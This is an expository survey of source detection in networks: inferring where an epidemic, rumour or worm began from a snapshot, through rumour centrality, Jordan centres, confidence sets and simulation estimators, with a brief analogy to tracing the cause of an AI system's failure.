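# Finding where a spread through a network began, and what this offers for tracing the cause of an AI failure

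## From the pattern a spread leaves to the place it began

Source detection is the problem of working out where a spread through a network began, given a record of how far it has got. The spread may be of a virus, a rumour, a computer worm or a contaminated food ingredient. Most research on epidemics instead forecasts a spread from a known start. Shah and Zaman (2010) could cite little or no earlier work on inferring an epidemic's source when they wrote *Rumors in a Network*, which tries to locate the origin of a rumour. The field has grown a good deal since, and a recent review by Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026), *Source Detection in Complex Networks*, treats the task as an inverse problem, in which the investigator infers the start from its effects.

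If two people met and both are now infected, either could have infected the other. *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks* (Brack, Sterchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a record of who is infected usually fits many possible starting points.

Criminal courts face the same two problems when one person accuses another of transmitting HIV. *Expert consensus statement on the science of HIV* (Barré‐Sinoussi, Abdool Karim and colleagues, 2018), written by twenty HIV scientists, warned that the order of the two positive tests does not show who caught the virus first. Genetic comparison can rule out the accusation if the two people's viruses are unrelated, but it cannot prove it. If the viruses are related, the accuser may have infected the accused, or a third person may have infected both. A third person is a realistic possibility. In *Viral Linkage in HIV-1 Seroconverters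 and Their Partners*, a study of African couples in which one partner had HIV at the outset, 26.5% of the new infections did not come from that partner.

Some researchers exclude such cases. *High secondary attack rate and persistence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies*, a Finnish study of COVID-19 in households, left a household out of its transmission analysis if the first person diagnosed and another infected member fell ill at the same time.

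### Networks, snapshots and spreading models

A network consists of nodes (people, computers, firms) and edges, which join nodes that can pass something to each other. An edge shows only that transmission was possible, so a list of who met whom doesn't show which meetings spread the infection. The timing of the meetings rules out some routes. If A met B on Monday and B met C on Tuesday, an infection can travel from A through B to C, but not from C to A.

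The source is the node where the spread began. A snapshot records which nodes are affected at one moment, but not the order in which the spread reached them. It is complete if it covers every node and partial if it doesn't.

Reasoning backwards from a snapshot requires a rule for reasoning forwards. A forward model gives the probability of each outcome for each possible source. Three spreading models come up repeatedly:

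- In the SI model (susceptible–infected), an infected node can infect a susceptible neighbour, and a node that catches the infection keeps it for good.
- The SIR model adds recovery. An infected node has some chance of recovering at each time step, and is immune afterwards.
- In the independent-cascade model, which Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, applied to the adoption of products and ideas, a newly active node gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbour. If the attempt fails, it never tries that neighbour again.

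The choice of model affects who could be the source. Under SI, the source must still be infected, so an investigator with a complete snapshot can rule out everyone who is healthy. Under SIR, the source may have recovered. If the records show only who is infectious today, as Zhan and colleagues point out, they don't distinguish recovered people from those who never caught the disease, and a search among current cases can miss the source.

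### Bayes' rule for a source

The standard way to weigh the candidates is Bayes' rule:

P(source | snapshot) ∝ P(snapshot | source) × P(source)

The left side is the posterior, the probability that a given node was the source, given the snapshot. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of this exact snapshot if that node was the source, which comes from the forward model. The last term is the prior, the probability that the node was the source before anyone looked at the snapshot. A uniform prior gives every candidate the same probability. To calculate the posteriors, one multiplies likelihood by prior for each candidate, then divides each product by the total so that the posteriors add up to one.

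Suppose that whichever of the two people, A or B, is infected first passes the infection to the other with probability 0.3. The snapshot "both infected" then has likelihood 0.3 whether A or B was the source, so the likelihoods cancel and the posterior equals the prior. If the investigator starts at 90% for A because A has just come back from a region with an outbreak, the investigator is still at 90% after seeing the snapshot.

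Now suppose that A, when infected, passes the disease on with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the spread began at A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The snapshot is the same as before, but knowledge of how the infection spreads has broken the tie, so the 75% is wrong if that knowledge is wrong.

An investigator who must name one node can pick the one with the highest likelihood, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. With a uniform prior, this node also has the highest posterior, so it is the guess most likely to be right. It may still be a poor guess, as a small example from Shah and Zaman shows. A hub has four neighbours, each with one further contact, and a rumour has reached only the hub and those neighbours. The rumour follows an SI model in which every edge from an informed node to an uninformed one is equally likely to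 carry it next.

If the hub started the rumour, the first step must land on a neighbour. Before each later step, four edges lead to uninformed nodes. Three of them lead to remaining neighbours at the second step, two at the third and one at the fourth, so the likelihood is 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4, or 3/32. If a neighbour started it, the first step had a probability of 1/2 of going to the hub rather than to the neighbour's outside contact. The same three fractions then apply, giving 3/64.

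So the hub is twice as likely as any single neighbour to be the source, but there are four neighbours. With a uniform prior, the hub's posterior probability is 1/3 and each neighbour's is 1/6. An investigator who names the hub is making the best available guess and will be wrong two times in three, even with a complete snapshot, a known network and a correct forward model. This is a reason to ask for the whole posterior, or at least a ranked list, instead of a single name.

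More data of the right kind would help here, though in some cases no amount of the available kind would. A source is identifiable when different sources give different distributions of observations, so that enough data could in principle tell them apart. Perhaps surprisingly, the source in the two-person case is identifiable, because the infection sometimes fails to pass and the snapshot then shows only one infected person, who must be the source. A single snapshot with both people infected is ambiguous, but snapshots of many separate outbreaks started by the same person would eventually reveal who it was.

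Zhan and colleagues give an example that fails the test. Three nodes stand in a line, the source is one of the two ends, and each step takes exactly one unit of time. The only sensor is at the middle node, and it records when the infection arrives. The infection arrives at time one from either end, so repeating the outbreak a thousand times would not help identify the source. A single observation of which end was infected at the start would identify it.

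### First, first reported, most central, necessary

People who ask where an outbreak "started" may have any of four nodes in mind, and the four often differ.

Source detection tries to find the first affected node. Epidemiologists call the person who brings a disease into a group the primary case, and the first patient health authorities notice the index case. Giesecke (2014), in a letter to the *Lancet*, complained that scientists and journalists confused the two. In the West African Ebola epidemic, the primary case would be a child who may have had contact with an infected animal in December 2013, and the index case would be the first person or group diagnosed the following March. Giesecke tied the primary case to the epidemiology of the outbreak and the index case to the surveillance system, which seems right, because the index case depends on who went to a doctor and who ran a test.

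Even in a small outbreak, the first person identified as a case may not be the first infected. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 among children and staff in German daycare centres* reconstructed infections from symptoms, tests and known exposures, and found convincing evidence in four daycare groups that someone other than the index case had caught the virus first. In two of the four, the index case was an adult and the person probably infected first was a child.

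Mistaking the first confirmed case for the source can produce a wrong account of how an outbreak began. The first confirmed COVID-19 patient in the United States had returned to Washington state from Wuhan on 15 January 2020. About six weeks later, researchers sequenced a similar virus from a Seattle-area patient who had apparently caught it locally, and the traveller became the suspected source. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* treated descent from the traveller's virus as the simplest explanation of the outbreak, but cautioned that the virus passes between people faster than it mutates, so the traveller could be on a side branch of the real transmission tree.

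Worobey, Pekar and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, tested the suspicion with a forward model. They simulated 1,000 epidemics that began with the traveller, sampled 294 viral genomes from each, and compared the resulting family trees with the real one. In the real tree, two mutations separated the outbreak from the traveller's virus, with nothing in between. None of the simulations produced that pattern. A later, larger sample of real genomes included one stray lineage, which weakened the result and left the traveller as merely an unlikely source, at odds of roughly one in a hundred. They favour a separate introduction around 1 February, but the uncertainty on that date runs from 14 January to 15 February, which includes the day the traveller landed. The case against the traveller as the source therefore rests mainly on the shape of the tree.

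The most central node is defined by its position. Two of the several measures of centrality, rumour centrality and the Jordan centre, serve as estimates of the source because under some spreading models the origin tends to lie near the middle of the affected region. This tendency can leave much uncertainty, as in the example where the hub had only a one-in-three posterior probability of being the source. Centrality is also easy to confuse with influence. Kempe and colleagues defined the influence of a set of nodes as the expected number of nodes that end up active if the spread starts from that set. This measure is useful to a marketer deciding who should get free samples, but it concerns spreads that might happen, and the one that did happen may have begun at a node with little influence.

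The last of the four is the node whose removal would have prevented the outcome, which is usually what people want to find when they assign blame or plan prevention. Philosophers and lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives its basic form as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The source of a spread can fail this test. Suppose one employee brings a virus into an office on Monday and another, infected elsewhere, comes in on Wednesday. The first employee is the source of the outbreak, but without them the office would probably still have had one, two days later. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) handles such backup causes by changing the test to check whether the effect disappears when the actual cause and the causes it pre-empted are all removed.

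Worobey and colleagues concluded that serial, independent introductions of the COVID-19 virus set off the major outbreaks in the United States and Europe, so keeping out any one infected traveller might not have prevented the epidemic. A node can also pass the but-for test without being the source. If an infection can only pass along a chain of three people, removing the second protects the third just as well as removing the first.

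### The same question about an AI system

The AI systems discussed here learn their behaviour from data in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main ones. In pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a more specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the training process rewards outputs the developers want and penalises outputs they do not. An AI agent is a model connected by extra software to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, so that it can plan and act towards a goal with much less human help.

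Different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how most of the advanced models are developed. Suppose an agent built this way deletes a customer's records, or a chatbot begins to give dangerous advice. The problem may have started with a batch of documents in pretraining, a few hundred bad examples in fine-tuning, a badly chosen reward, an earlier model whose outputs were used as training data, or a message from another agent a minute earlier. An investigator will usually have the finished model, its behaviour and perhaps some logs. Can the investigator work out from the system's final state what started the problem?

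## What can be proved about finding a source on a tree

The hub with four neighbours in the last section was small enough to work out by hand, but a spread that affects a few hundred nodes could have unfolded in too many ways to add up their probabilities one at a time. Most proofs in this field therefore assume the network is a tree, meaning a connected network without cycles. Exactly one path joins any two nodes of a tree, so if we assume a given node was the source, we know who infected whom but not in what order. Theory has not got far beyond trees, and Tan and Yu (2023) write in their book-length survey, *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks*, that source identification is understood only for the simplest network shapes.

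### Counting the possible orders

Shah and Zaman start from an infinite regular tree, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, the degree d. Because the tree is infinite, the rumour never reaches a boundary. The rumour follows the SI model, and the time it takes to cross an edge has the same exponential distribution for every edge. The investigator has a complete snapshot, no information about timing, and a uniform prior over the infected nodes.

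Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so at any moment every exposed node (an uninfected node with an infected neighbour) is equally likely to be infected next. At the start, the exposed nodes are the source's d neighbours. Each new infection removes one node from the exposed set and adds d − 1, a net gain of d − 2. When k nodes are infected, counting the source, there are therefore d + (k − 1)(d − 2) exposed nodes, whichever nodes are infected. The probability of any order of infection is the product of one over this number for k = 1 to N − 1, where N is the final number of infected nodes. This product is the same for every order and every source, so a node's likelihood of being the source is proportional to the number of possible infection orders that start there.

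Shah and Zaman call this number the rumour centrality of the node, R(v), and give a formula for it:

R(v) = N! / (product of T(u) over all infected nodes u)

Here T(u) is the number of nodes in the subtree that hangs from u when v is at the top, including u itself. We can derive the formula by placing the N nodes in a queue. The source v must come first. The number of ways to divide the other N − 1 places among its branches is (N − 1)! divided by the product of the factorials of the branch sizes. The same argument applies inside each branch, and most of the factorials cancel when we multiply the counts.

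In this example, five nodes in a row are infected, on a line that continues in both directions. With an end node at the top, the subtree sizes are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so R is 120/120, or 1, because the rumour can only have spread in one order. With the middle node at the top, the sizes are 5, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so R is 120/20, or 6. The values of R for the five nodes, from one end to the other, are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. They add up to 16, so the middle node has a posterior probability of 6/16, or 37.5%.

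These counts are the binomial coefficients, because each order is a sequence of moves left and right. Each node added to the line doubles the total number of orders but slightly less than doubles the count for the middle node, so the middle node's share shrinks. With 101 infected nodes, its posterior probability of being the source is about 8%, and with 10,001 it is about 0.8%.

Counting all this for a large tree is surprisingly cheap. If u and v are neighbours, only two subtree sizes change when the top moves from v to u, and so

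R(u) = R(v) × T(u) / (N − T(u)),

with T(u) measured from v. Shah and Zaman's algorithm makes one sweep from the outermost nodes inwards to add up subtree sizes, which gives R for one chosen node, and a second sweep outwards to get all the others from the rule above. The work grows only in proportion to N. On the five-node line, starting from an end, the second sweep gives 1, then 1 × 4/1 = 4, then 4 × 3/2 = 6, and so on down again.

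Under this rule, moving to a neighbour raises the count only if more than half of the infected nodes lie on that neighbour's side. The node with the highest count, called the rumour centre, therefore has no branch holding more than half of the infected nodes. A tree has at most two such nodes. Tan and Yu note that the rumour centre is the node graph theorists call the centroid, and that it has the smallest total distance to all the others.

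### How often the best guess is right

The rumour centre is the true source as long as none of the source's d branches contains more than half of the infected nodes. At most one branch can, so the chance of failure is the sum of the branches' individual chances of containing more than half. If that chance is h for each branch, the best guess is right with probability 1 − dh.

On a line, each of the two branches always has exactly one exposed node, so each new infection is equally likely to go left or right. After a long time, one side is almost always ahead, so h is 1/2 and the detection probability is 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0. Shah and Zaman prove that this probability falls to zero at least as fast as one over the square root of the elapsed time.

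At degree 3, each branch also begins with one exposed node, but every infection replaces one exposed node with two, so a branch that gets ahead is more likely to get the next infection. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, connect this to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The three branches' shares of the infection settle down in the long run, and every division into three shares is equally likely, as if someone had broken a stick at two random points. Any given piece is longer than half the stick with probability 1/4. Only one piece can be that long, so the probability that one of the three is longer than half is 3/4, and the detection probability is the remaining 1/4.

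The same paper gives the answer for every degree from 3 upwards:

P(correct) = d × I(1/(d − 2), (d − 1)/(d − 2)) − (d − 1)

The function I is the chance that a beta-distributed variable with those two parameters is below one half, which is the chance that a given branch holds less than half of the infected nodes. The result rises from 1/4 at degree 3 towards 1 − ln 2, about 0.307, as the degree grows. These are limits for very large outbreaks.

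The detection probability stays this low partly because, right after the first transmission, the source and the first node it infects each have d − 1 uninfected neighbours. The later spread is equally likely to favour either of them, so no method that uses only the snapshot can have a detection probability above 1/2. Later infected nodes that outgrow both of them lower it further.

Wrong guesses tend to be nodes that were infected early. Shah and Zaman also derive the chance that the rumour centre is the kth node infected, and at degree 3 their formula reduces to k/2^(k+1). The guess is the source in 1/4 of cases, the second node infected in another 1/4, the third in 3/16 and the fourth in 1/8. So in 13 cases out of 16 it is one of the first four to have heard the rumour, even if thousands have heard it since. An investigator who can ask people who told them is therefore in a much better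 position than the figure of 1/4 suggests.

The source is easier to find on trees that grow more slowly. Shah and Zaman consider "geometric" trees, in which the number of nodes at distance r within each of the source's branches stays between b × r^α and c × r^α for some α above zero. If the source has at least three neighbours, and their number exceeds c/b + 1, the chance that the rumour centre is the source tends to 1. In a regular tree of degree 3 or more, the number of nodes grows exponentially with distance, so an early lead that one branch gains by chance compounds. In a geometric tree, such leads average out and the branches stay in balance. The 2011 paper proves the result for any common distribution of spreading times, not only the exponential.

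### When some nodes have more neighbours than others

These proofs rely heavily on every node having the same degree. In the last section's example, where the degrees differ, the hub was twice as likely as any one of its four neighbours to have started the rumour. But its rumour centrality is four times as high as a neighbour's, because 4!, or 24, orders start at the hub and only 3!, or 6, at a given neighbour. Rumour centrality counts every order equally, even though each order that starts at a neighbour is twice as probable as one that starts at the hub. Treating the counts as likelihoods would give the hub a posterior of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

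Shah and Zaman correct for this by multiplying each node's count by the probability of one typical order, in which the rumour reaches nearer nodes before more distant ones. In this example the correction gives exactly the right ratio, because all orders from the same node are equally probable, but in other cases it is an approximation. They also use a version of it as a rule of thumb for networks with cycles, where they rely on simulations.

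Unequal degrees can cause worse errors than a wrong ratio. In *Confidence Sets for the Source of a Diffusion in Regular Trees*, Khim and Loh (2015) join two infinite regular trees by a single edge, one sparse (for example, of degree 3) and one dense (for example, of degree 10). The rumour starts on the sparse side and eventually crosses the edge. Each infection on the dense side exposes many more nodes than one on the sparse side, so the dense side soon contains most of the infected nodes in the snapshot. Khim and Loh prove that the node where the rumour entered the dense tree eventually outranks the true source with a probability approaching 1, however far apart the two are. They address this by searching the two halves separately and reporting candidates from both, which makes the list of candidates longer and works only because the investigator can see where the halves meet.

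### The likeliest single history

The counting argument also fails when nodes can recover, as in the SIR model, because different infection orders then have different probabilities even on a regular tree, and the source may no longer be among the infected nodes. *Information Source Detection in the SIR Model* (Zhu and Ying, 2012) studies a version with discrete time steps. At each step, an infected node infects each susceptible neighbour with probability q and recovers with probability p. The investigator sees which nodes are infected now, but cannot tell recovered nodes from those the infection never reached, and does not know when the spread began. Computing the exact likelihood would mean summing over every possible combination of infection and recovery times, and the number of combinations grows at least as fast as t^N for t steps and a network of N nodes.

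Zhu and Ying look for the single most probable history that fits the snapshot, rather than summing over histories, and name the node where it starts. For infinite trees, they first prove that the most probable history from any given source lasts the shortest time possible, which is the distance from that source to the furthest infected node. A longer history is less probable because it requires more chance events, such as infected nodes staying infected for another step while their healthy neighbours escape infection again. They then show that, of two adjacent nodes, the one closer to its furthest infected node has the more probable best history. From any other node, there is a path along which this distance keeps falling until it reaches its minimum, so the most probable history starts at the Jordan centre, the node whose greatest distance to any infected node is smallest.

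An algorithm finds the Jordan centre by running a spread in reverse. Every infected node sends out a message with its own name, and every node passes on each new name it receives, one edge per step. The first node to collect all the names is the Jordan centre. If several finish together, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest total distance to the infected nodes. The method needs the map and the snapshot, but not p or q.

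The best single history and the sum over histories can give different estimates of the source. Suppose a rumour has reached a hub, six leaves attached to it, and a tail of four nodes in a row leading from it. The table gives each node's share of the possible infection orders and its distance to the farthest infected node, which the Jordan centre minimises. Under Shah and Zaman's assumptions, the share is the node's posterior probability of being the source if the underlying tree is regular with degree 7 or more.

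| Node | Share of infection orders | Distance to furthest infected node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hub | 210/512 (41%) | 4 |
| Each of the six leaves | 21/512 (4%) | 5 |
| First tail node | 120/512 (23%) | 3 |
| Second tail node | 45/512 (9%) | 3 |
| Third tail node | 10/512 (2%) | 4 |
| Last tail node | 1/512 (0.2%) | 5 |

Rumour centrality ranks the hub first because the six leaves make up more than half of the infected nodes. By the Jordan criterion, the first two tail nodes tie, and the tie-break selects the first, which is closer to the leaves. The Jordan centre would be the same even if five of the leaves were healthy.

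Which answer is better depends on how much transmission times vary. If they vary a lot, a long tail may be due to chance, so it makes sense to count all the nodes. If the rumour moves at a steady pace, the length of the tail is good evidence of how long it has been travelling. In the extreme case where every informed node tells all its neighbours at the next step, the infected region of a regular tree is a ball centred on the source, so both criteria always find the source.

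The most-likely-history criterion has a weaker guarantee than maximum likelihood. Zhu and Ying (2013) acknowledge in their follow-up, *A Robust Information Source Estimator with Sparse Observations*, that their estimator need not be the node most likely to have led to the observation. They do prove that on a regular tree where the degree times q is greater than 1, the Jordan centre lies within a constant distance of the true source with high probability, regardless of how many nodes have caught the infection or when the snapshot was taken. The follow-up extends this result to unequal infection and recovery probabilities and to partial snapshots, under two conditions. The smallest number of children any node has, multiplied by the lowest infection probability, must exceed 1, and any large enough group of infected nodes must almost certainly include one that the investigator sees. Independent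 reporting by, say, 5% of infected nodes would satisfy the second condition, but reports from only one neighbourhood would not.

Luo, Tay and Leng (2014), in *On the Universality of Jordan Centers for Estimating Infection Sources in Tree Networks*, prove that the Jordan centre of an infection on an infinite tree is the start of the most likely history under SI, SIR, and a model in which recovered nodes can relapse. An investigator may therefore not need to know which of these models applies. This is useful for a new disease whose infection rates nobody has measured, but the theorem does restrict those rates. Under SI, if α is the lowest infection probability of any node and β the highest, then β may not exceed α/(1 − α)². When the hardest node to infect has a probability of 0.1 per step, the easiest may have at most about 0.12. The restriction disappears once α reaches 0.382. Under SIR there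 is a limit on how long nodes stay infected, which also tightens as α and β move apart. For infections that nodes can catch repeatedly, the proof covers only regular trees on which all nodes have the same rates and an infected node is at least as likely to stay infected as a susceptible one is to catch the infection. The result therefore covers several models, but only for the most-likely-history criterion and only if nodes are fairly similar or the infection is quite contagious.

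### A short list of suspects

An investigator can often rule out some sources before looking at the snapshot. For example, chemicals that pollute a water network can only have entered at certain vulnerable points. In *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*, Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013) keep the regular tree, the SI model and the complete snapshot, but assume that the source is one of a known, finite set of equally likely suspects.

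Having a list of suspects helps a lot, and the branch argument explains why. If the suspects form a connected group, the best guess is wrong only when a branch that begins with another suspect holds more than half of the infected nodes. At degree 3, each suspected neighbour subtracts 1/4 from the detection probability. With no list, every node has three suspected neighbours, so the probability is 1/4, as before. A connected group of k suspects has only k − 1 edges inside it, so the average suspect has fewer than two suspected neighbours, and the detection probability is 1/2 + 1/(2k). This is 75% for two adjacent suspects and 55% for ten connected suspects, compared with 10% for a random pick from the list of ten.

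Dong and colleagues prove that the detection probability is at least 1/2 for a connected list of suspects of any finite length, at any degree of 3 or more, once the outbreak has grown far beyond the list. The probability approaches 1 as the degree rises, because a given neighbour of the source is then less likely to have caught the rumour early. Suspects who are all next to each other are the hardest to tell apart. With only two suspects, detection becomes more likely as the distance between them grows. They also prove that, with or without a list of adjacent suspects, the detection probability falls steadily as the number of infected nodes grows, so an early snapshot is more useful than a late one.

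All of this assumes that the real source is on the list. If it is not, the method will still name someone.

### Several spreads from one source

A source may start several spreads, as when one account starts ten rumours, and each spread leaves its own snapshot. If the spreads are independent, the investigator can multiply each candidate source's likelihoods across the snapshots.

Suppose that someone on a line of people starts two rumours. One reaches persons 1 to 5 and the other reaches persons 3 to 7, so only persons 3, 4 and 5 could have started both. In each snapshot, the five people have counts of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, in order. Multiplying each candidate's two counts gives 6 × 1 = 6 for person 3, 4 × 4 = 16 for person 4 and 1 × 6 = 6 for person 5. Person 4 therefore has a posterior probability of 16/28, or 57%, although neither snapshot alone would have put that person first.

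Wang, Dong and colleagues (2015) report in *Rooting our Rumor Sources in Online Social Networks* that independent observations can greatly improve detection on trees. Rácz and Richey (2021) state the theorem in *Rumor Source Detection With Multiple Observations Under Adaptive Diffusions*. For SI spreads on infinite regular trees of degree 3 or more, the probability of detecting the source rises with the number of independent spreads and approaches 1 exponentially fast. Once the investigator has a complete snapshot of an SI spread, later snapshots of the same spread add no information about the source, because the rest of its course depends only on who was infected at that moment.

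Rácz and Richey study a spread designed to hide its author, using a protocol that Fanti and colleagues had proposed for anonymous messaging apps. The message spreads evenly around a moving centre, which starts at the author, steps to a random neighbour, and from then on either stays put or moves further away. At every even time step, the informed region is a perfect ball around the current centre. With the right settings, every member of the ball is equally likely to be the author except the one at the centre, who cannot be. Rumour centrality and the Jordan criterion would both select the centre, so both would be wrong every time. Although the forward model is different, the snapshot looks just like one from the steady spread described earlier, in which the centre was certain to be the source.

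Once an author has sent three independent messages, the protocol can no longer keep the chance of detection close to zero. If the three centres lie in different branches leading out from the author, the paths that join them meet at exactly one node, the author. This identifies the author with probability at least (d − 1)(d − 2)/d², which is 22% at degree d = 3 and 72% at d = 10, whatever settings the protocol uses. With two messages, a well-chosen version of the protocol can still push the detection probability towards zero, but only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

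### A set of candidates instead of one name

Since the best single guess is often wrong, an investigator may prefer a list that contains the source with, say, 95% probability. *Finding Adam in random growing trees* (Bubeck, Devroye and Lugosi, 2014) proves that this list need not get longer as the outbreak grows.

In the uniform attachment model, a tree grows without an underlying network, and each new node joins one existing node chosen at random. The investigator sees the final tree without any dates and lists candidates for the first node. Ranking nodes by the size of their largest branch, smallest first, works better than ranking them by number of neighbours. Older nodes have had more time to gain neighbours, but a list chosen that way would have to grow with the logarithm of the tree's size. With the branch ranking, a list of at least 2.5 × ln(1/ε)/ε nodes has at most a 4ε/(1 − ε) chance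 of missing the first node of a very large tree. For a 5% risk of a miss, the list needs about 890 nodes, whether the tree has a million nodes or a billion.

Ranking by rumour centrality shortens the list considerably when the tolerated risk is small. Bubeck and colleagues showed that any method needs at least exp(c√ln(1/ε)) names, where ε is now the risk of missing the founder and c is some constant. This is because, in rare cases, the first few arrivals form a chain with the founder at one end and everyone else joins beyond the other end, which makes the founder look like a latecomer. Addario-Berry, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) proved in *Optimal Root Recovery for Uniform Attachment Trees and d-Regular Growing Trees* that a list of this order is enough.

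The task is harder under preferential attachment, where new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours. The list must then contain at least c/ε nodes, and *Eve, Adam and the Preferential Attachment Tree* (Contat, Curien and colleagues, 2023) shows that roughly this many are enough. According to the lecture notes *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016), the task is harder because if few nodes join the founder early on, by chance, preferential attachment amplifies the shortfall.

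For a rumour on an existing network, Khim and Loh proved the corresponding result under SI on infinite regular trees of degree 3 or more. A list of C/ε nodes is enough, where C depends on the degree but not on the number of infected nodes. Addario-Berry and colleagues later reduced the required length to the same order as for uniform attachment. On a line, no list of fixed length is enough, because the distance between the source and the middle of the infected nodes tends to grow as the rumour spreads.

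A list whose length doesn't depend on the size of the outbreak can still be very long. According to *Diffusion Source Identification on Networks with Statistical Confidence* (2021), Khim and Loh's method can require 4^11 names, more than four million, on a tree of degree 4. The number is this large because the proof uses generous constants, so it is a poor guide to how many names an investigator would really need. *Inference on the History of a Randomly Growing Tree* (2020) gives a more practical method. It computes the probability that each node came first, given the observed tree, then adds nodes from most to least probable until their total probability passes the target, including all nodes that tie for last place. The paper proves that, for the growing trees it studies, the resulting set contains the first node with at least the target probability.

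In the example of the hub with six leaves and a tail, the hub and the first two tail nodes together have 73% of the posterior probability. A 90% set must also include leaves, and because the leaves are all equally likely, it includes all six. The set then has nine of the eleven infected nodes and 98% of the probability, so a snapshot this small barely narrows down who started the rumour.

Observed networks usually contain some links that the spread never used, so these guarantees are of limited use unless they tolerate extra edges. Devroye, Lugosi and Maitra (2026), in *Finding Adam in noisy trees*, add random edges to a uniform attachment tree, and the investigator cannot tell these from the real ones. A list of fixed length still works as long as the average number of extra edges per node grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of nodes. The method first discards every node with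 few neighbours. Nodes from the earliest period of growth have many neighbours, so they remain, and the largest connected piece that is left is almost certainly a tree that contains the founder. The method then ranks the nodes of that piece by the size of their largest branch. (The paper calls this ranking "Jordan centrality", although it does not use the distances that define the Jordan centre.) Whether a list of fixed length can work with more noise is an open question.

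## Simulated outbreaks, with the right and the wrong spreading model

Almost all the guarantees in the last section are for trees. Networks of people who live, work or study together are full of cycles, so an infection can reach the same person by several routes. Rumour centrality does not count the possible histories correctly on such networks. Researchers instead work out what an outbreak from each candidate source would look like, often by simulating it many times, and compare the results with the real outbreak. This method can be used on any network, but the answer depends on the spreading model.

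### How cycles hide the source

Shah, Dehmamy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Patient Zero*, use a triangle to explain the difficulty. They start with a tree in which every node has three neighbours and an infection spreads outwards from the root. They then delete the root and join its three neighbours to one another. An outbreak that began at any of these three nodes could have produced the same pattern, so the best possible guess among them is right one time in three.

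They turn this into a rough limit for random networks, in which any two nodes are linked with probability p. If n nodes are infected, the source has about np infected neighbours, and it belongs to an infected triangle if any two of those neighbours are linked. With m = np(np − 1)/2 pairs of infected neighbours, the limit is

P(correct) < 1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − p)^m.

For a network of 100 nodes with about nine neighbours each, the formula gives 63% when half the nodes are infected and 35% when all of them are. It assumes that a triangle through the source always leaves three equally good candidates, which is too pessimistic in some cases. If one of the three has recovered and the other two are still ill, the recovered one is the better guess. The formula is therefore better read as an estimate than as an upper limit.

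Shah and colleagues also estimate a deadline after which, they say, no algorithm can find the source accurately. This is roughly the time an infection needs to fill the network, ln N / (γ(R0 − 1)), where N is the number of people, γ is the recovery rate, and R0 is the average number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. For a town of 100,000 people, an illness that lasts ten days and an R0 of 2, the deadline is about 115 days. *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection* (Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker, 2026) reports simulations on six networks of 34 to 327 nodes, in which accuracy fell more gradually as the outbreaks aged and levelled off above the level of random guessing among the affected nodes.

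### Counting matches

The most direct way to use simulations is also the easiest to understand. Antulov-Fantulin, Lančić and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of Patient Zero in Static and Temporal Networks*, call it direct Monte Carlo. The investigator picks a candidate, starts a simulated outbreak there, lets it run for as long as the real one has lasted, and checks whether it has reached exactly the same nodes. After many runs for every candidate, the posterior probability of candidate i is

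P(i | snapshot) = n_i / (sum of n_j over all candidates j),

where n_i is the number of runs from i that matched. If a million runs from each of three candidates give 60, 30 and 10 matches, the posteriors are 60%, 30% and 10%. This is Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, because the share of runs that match is an estimate of the likelihood. A run can stop early if it infects a node that the real outbreak missed, since it can no longer match.

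But matches are extremely rare. Under SIR, each node can be in one of three states, so a network of N nodes has 3^N possible snapshots, which is more than a billion for a troop of 19 baboons. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues used direct Monte Carlo on a lattice of 900 nodes, but they needed between a million and a hundred million runs per candidate, even though their outbreaks lasted only five time steps.

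Their soft-margin estimator gives partial credit for near misses. It scores each run by its Jaccard similarity to the real outbreak, which is the number of nodes that both outbreaks reached divided by the number that at least one of them reached. Suppose the real outbreak reached ten nodes. A run that reaches nine of the ten and nobody else has a similarity of 9/10. A run that reaches eight of the ten and two other nodes has a similarity of 8/12. The estimator then converts each similarity s into a weight,

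w = exp(−(s − 1)² / a²),

and averages the weights over all runs from a candidate to get its approximate likelihood. The width a controls how forgiving the comparison is. At a = 0.25, the two runs above have weights of 0.85 and 0.17. As a shrinks towards zero, only perfect matches count and the method turns back into direct Monte Carlo. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues use the smallest width at which the estimates have settled down.

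Under SIR, the similarity score treats infected and recovered nodes alike, so it ignores that someone who has already recovered is often more likely to be the source than someone who is still ill. As Brack and colleagues point out, the estimator then no longer converges to the right posterior, however many simulations one runs.

### How detectable is the source?

On the lattice, Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues could calculate posteriors accurately enough to measure how much a snapshot reveals about its source without relying on any shortcut. They used Shannon entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many candidates and low when it is concentrated on a few. They divided it by the entropy of a uniform distribution, so that 1 means all candidates are equally likely and 0 means only one is possible. The small example from the first section, in which a hub has a posterior of 1/3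 and each of four neighbours has 1/6, scores 0.97, so by this measure the snapshot reveals almost nothing about the source.

The lattice was a 30 × 30 grid, and p was the probability that an infected node infects a given neighbour in one step. Three regimes appeared:

- Below p = 0.2, entropy was high and the source was hard to detect.
- Between 0.2 and 0.7, entropy was intermediate.
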